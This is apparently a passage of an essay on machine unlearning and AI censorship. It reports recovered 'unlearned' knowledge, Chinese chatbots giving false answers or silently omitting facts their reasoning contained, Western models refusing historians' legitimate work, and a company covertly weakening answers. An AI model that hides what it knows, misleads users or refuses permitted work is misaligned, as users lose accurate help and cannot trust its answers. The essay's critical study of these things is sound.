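| The wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents is | Mudblood | Mudblood |

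The last two rows are leaks that Eldan and Russinovich themselves found. They argued that such leaks revealed only what a reader could learn from Wikipedia. They also warned that the method might work less well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas.

Most of the new answers are false statements rather than admissions of ignorance. A user who had never heard of Harry Potter would have no reason to doubt an answer that called him an actor.

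### Damage to related knowledge

The model's general abilities declined only slightly. Its score fell from 57.7% to 55.7% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a short description, and from 44.0% to 41.4% on a set of difficult science questions. But these tests don't show whether the model had also lost information about other fantasy novels, where collateral loss was more likely. Eldan and Russinovich expected the model to lose some closely related information, such as what it had learned from the Wikipedia article on the books, and suggested retraining the model on it afterwards.

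Later work has not removed this difficulty. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods still trade practicality, completeness and robustness against one another. A developer can always make a model forget more by damaging it more, so a low score on the target subject means little without tests on related subjects.

### Gone or only hidden

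Eldan and Russinovich published their model and invited others to look for remaining knowledge. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) tried ten prompts on a home computer. Two answers mentioned Harry Potter by name, and one of these attributed the series to the fantasy novelist Terry Pratchett. Another answer identified "he who shall not be named" as "Voldemar Grunther", a nonexistent video game character. In a further test, the model correctly named Rowling when asked why a man called Harry Potter might find his name a nuisance.

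Ten prompts are too few to estimate how often the model leaked, but they disprove the claim that the training had effectively erased its ability to recall the books. The near misses are harder to judge because the similarity of "Voldemar" to Voldemort is probably not a coincidence, yet the model no longer gave the right name or story.

A model can also appear to have forgotten something even if its weights haven't changed. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested instructions and filters as substitutes for further training. When given the start of a sentence about Hermione's time-travel device, one Llama 2 model replied that it had never heard of such a thing. This reply counted as successful unlearning in the test, although the model still had the same knowledge.

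Researchers have since recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge from many models. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) looked for it in the models' hidden states, the numbers they compute on the way to an answer. After unlearning by three common methods, the models stopped giving the unwanted answers, but separate decoding programs could still read those answers from the hidden states. Earlier studies had mostly used simple linear decoders, and another unlearning method, RMU, had seemed robust when tested with them. However, a powerful decoder can overstate how much knowledge remains, because it can learn some answers during its own training rather than read them from the model.

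*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more promising approach, in which the model stores what it learns from a particular source in a separate component, called a sink, that the developer can switch off. Given a prompt based on the first Harry Potter novel's opening line, the model wrote about Hogwarts with the Harry Potter sink on, but rambled about a meeting of colleges in Massachusetts with it off. With the sink off, it also matched a model trained without the books, both in how well it predicted their text and on a test of knowledge beyond memorised passages.

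That is much stronger evidence of removal than a low score on a list of prompts, because the experiment included a model that had never learned the books. But developers have to build the sinks into a model before training it, so the method can't remove content from the models people already use. They also have to decide in advance which sources they might want to switch off.

### Removing data, removing knowledge and blocking outputs

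Even with a method that worked perfectly, people would still have to decide what to remove. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues argue that researchers and policymakers often confuse different aims: removing certain documents, removing knowledge that a model has put together from many documents, and stopping it from producing certain answers. These aims require different methods.

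Removing content from training data may not stop a model from generating it. A model retrained without a particular phone number might still generate that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator, learned only from pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them, and not from Disney's copyrighted images. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs of him.

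Knowledge is harder to remove than data because it has no clear boundary. School chemistry is enough to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules, but a model without it would be useless for much legitimate work. Cooper and colleagues also point out that a harmless answer can supply the one step a dangerous user is missing. No change to the model can prevent this, since the danger depends on what the user already knows.

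Blocking outputs can require a developer to keep the unwanted knowledge. A filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block pictures of him, so a company might remove him from its image generator and still need a filter that can recognise him. The filter might also block parodies that copyright law allows.

Whether removal or suppression matters more depends on the complaint. Someone who objects that a company used their personal data without consent might be satisfied if the company removed it, even if the model could still make guesses about them. Someone who fears exposure needs the model to stop revealing the information. Cooper and colleagues compare this with a 2019 European ruling that Google should hide certain links from people searching in the EU but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

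Supporters of unlearning can accept much of this argument. *Unlearning in LLMs* calls it an essential capability, for reasons including privacy and copyright, but describes current methods as immature. Cooper and colleagues themselves allow it a limited role, suggesting that a court or regulator could ask whether a company made a reasonable effort rather than demand that unwanted content never appear. Eldan and Russinovich's model would probably do well by that standard, since it cost very little to make and no longer recited the plots. The same leak rate would be much less acceptable for instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

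### Political answers from Chinese chatbots

Political censorship in Chinese chatbots provides extensive evidence on refusals because the government requires companies to restrict what their models tell the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, providers must pass a security assessment before releasing services that could influence public opinion.

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions were about events or people the Chinese government was known to have censored. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter, even with refusals excluded.

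About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, although two of the Chinese models were within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answer avoided the subject of internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet according to law.

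Chinese training data could explain part of the difference, because the web pages in it are already censored. If it explained the whole difference, each model should have been much more open in English than in Chinese. The models did refuse less often in English, but language mattered much less than the country where the model was developed. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on less sensitive questions, so poorer technology is not a good explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rules. This fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that their study can't establish the cause. They tested models from 2023 and early 2025, so the rates may not describe current ones.

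Counting refusals also misses some censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model rarely refused outright, but its answers left out material that appeared in its reasoning, most often when prompts mentioned the Chinese government or called on people to act. The reasoning was therefore close to an uncut copy of the answer, but users who read only the answer would not see that anything was missing.

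*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models often deflected political requests in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels. An audit that counted only refusals would miss these answers. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in models from all three groups, mostly on subjects sensitive for the provider's home audience. Each model typically either refused or omitted facts, so a provider whose model omits facts could look more open than one whose model refuses.

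Companies impose these limits through training and through filters on their online services. Downloading an open-weight model avoids the filters but not the effects of training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship also appeared in smaller models trained on its answers. The starting model may matter too. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that a version of R1 built on the American Llama model stated falsehoods much less often than R1 itself.

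Casademunt and colleagues mainly studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models frequently gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones with specific details. They could also judge whether their own answers were false almost as well as an uncensored model. The models had therefore learned facts that their usual answers denied, which they could hardly have done if censorship of the web had kept those facts out of the training corpus.

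The researchers chose questions that had produced especially inaccurate answers, so the results don't show how often Qwen3 is wrong about Chinese politics in general. But they show that a false answer is poor evidence that a model lacks the correct information. Information about Liu Xiaobo's life may be missing from one model and present but suppressed in another. If both describe him as the same made-up scientist, a user can't tell which model lacks the information.

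### Announced and silent limits

Western models also stop historians from working with offensive material, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, and de Blacquiere-Clarkson report in *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’* that Google's Gemini Advanced stopped partway through digitising a Nazi German document, with a message that it could not complete the task. A safety filter is a plausible cause, but the article gives the incident one sentence and doesn't identify the document or the user, so a technical fault is also possible.

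The same article describes researchers who asked an AI system for a poster titled "GenAI and Genocide Studies". The system flagged "genocide" as inappropriate and suggested "G Studies" instead. Both failures were at least obvious, so the historian could transcribe the rest of the document by hand and the conference organisers could reject the new title. A model that completed the transcription but softened the Nazi author's language without flagging the change would have done more harm, because later readers might have quoted the result as evidence.

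In June 2026 Anthropic tried a silent limit on Claude Fable 5, a model it had just released to the public. Its safeguards made answers less useful when a request concerned developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up competitors who might take fewer precautions. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page document about the model, but would not tell users when their own answers were limited.

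AI researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limit visible. Flagged requests would now go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would be notified. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limit at first. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, and Anthropic expected it to flag very few harmless requests by mistake.

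This is an advantage if the hidden limit fools the people it targets. Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether it would. One expected a well-funded competitor to recognise the weakened answers within hours and treat them as refusals. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model's best work on a subject would have nothing to compare the weakened answers with.

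The second commenter's point applies even more to honest users, who have less time and money for testing. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether it came from the limits of the model's ability, an ordinary mistake or a deliberate restriction. The 0.03% figure therefore understates the harm, because everyone working near the restricted subject had reason to doubt answers that nobody had weakened. Users also can't report a mistaken restriction they can't see, so a company would have trouble checking whether its hidden limit was as narrow as it hoped.

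Anthropic then rewrote the passage in its *System Card* (2026) that had disclosed the limit, and listed the change in a note at the front. The rewrite removed the original description, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) had already copied part of it. Readers who find the note can therefore compare the two versions, as Soviet subscribers could when they received the replacement for the Beria pages.

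### Different models for different users

Anthropic had at first kept models of this class from the public. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defended computer systems or maintained critical software, through its Project Glasswing programme, because it was concerned about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Like the Church's reading licences, this arrangement depended on choosing trustworthy users.

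Two months later Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity restrictions lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, along with suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic said that it would tell users whenever a request was rerouted and that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

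Individual users' experiences could differ greatly from that average. Anthropic had chosen to redirect most biology and chemistry requests, so a biologist might meet the restriction all day while a novelist never saw it. Silicon Canals reported that even routine questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines went to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would catch harmless requests and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. It put recall ahead of precision, but each mistake did less harm than a refusal would have, because the user still got an answer from a capable model.

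Anthropic also planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model without the biology and chemistry restrictions. Approved users would lose nothing in their own field. Unlearning and filtering the training corpus can't offer this if everyone uses the same model. But the protection depends on choosing those users well and keeping the weights secure, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic kept the two forms in its September release. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 was available to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.
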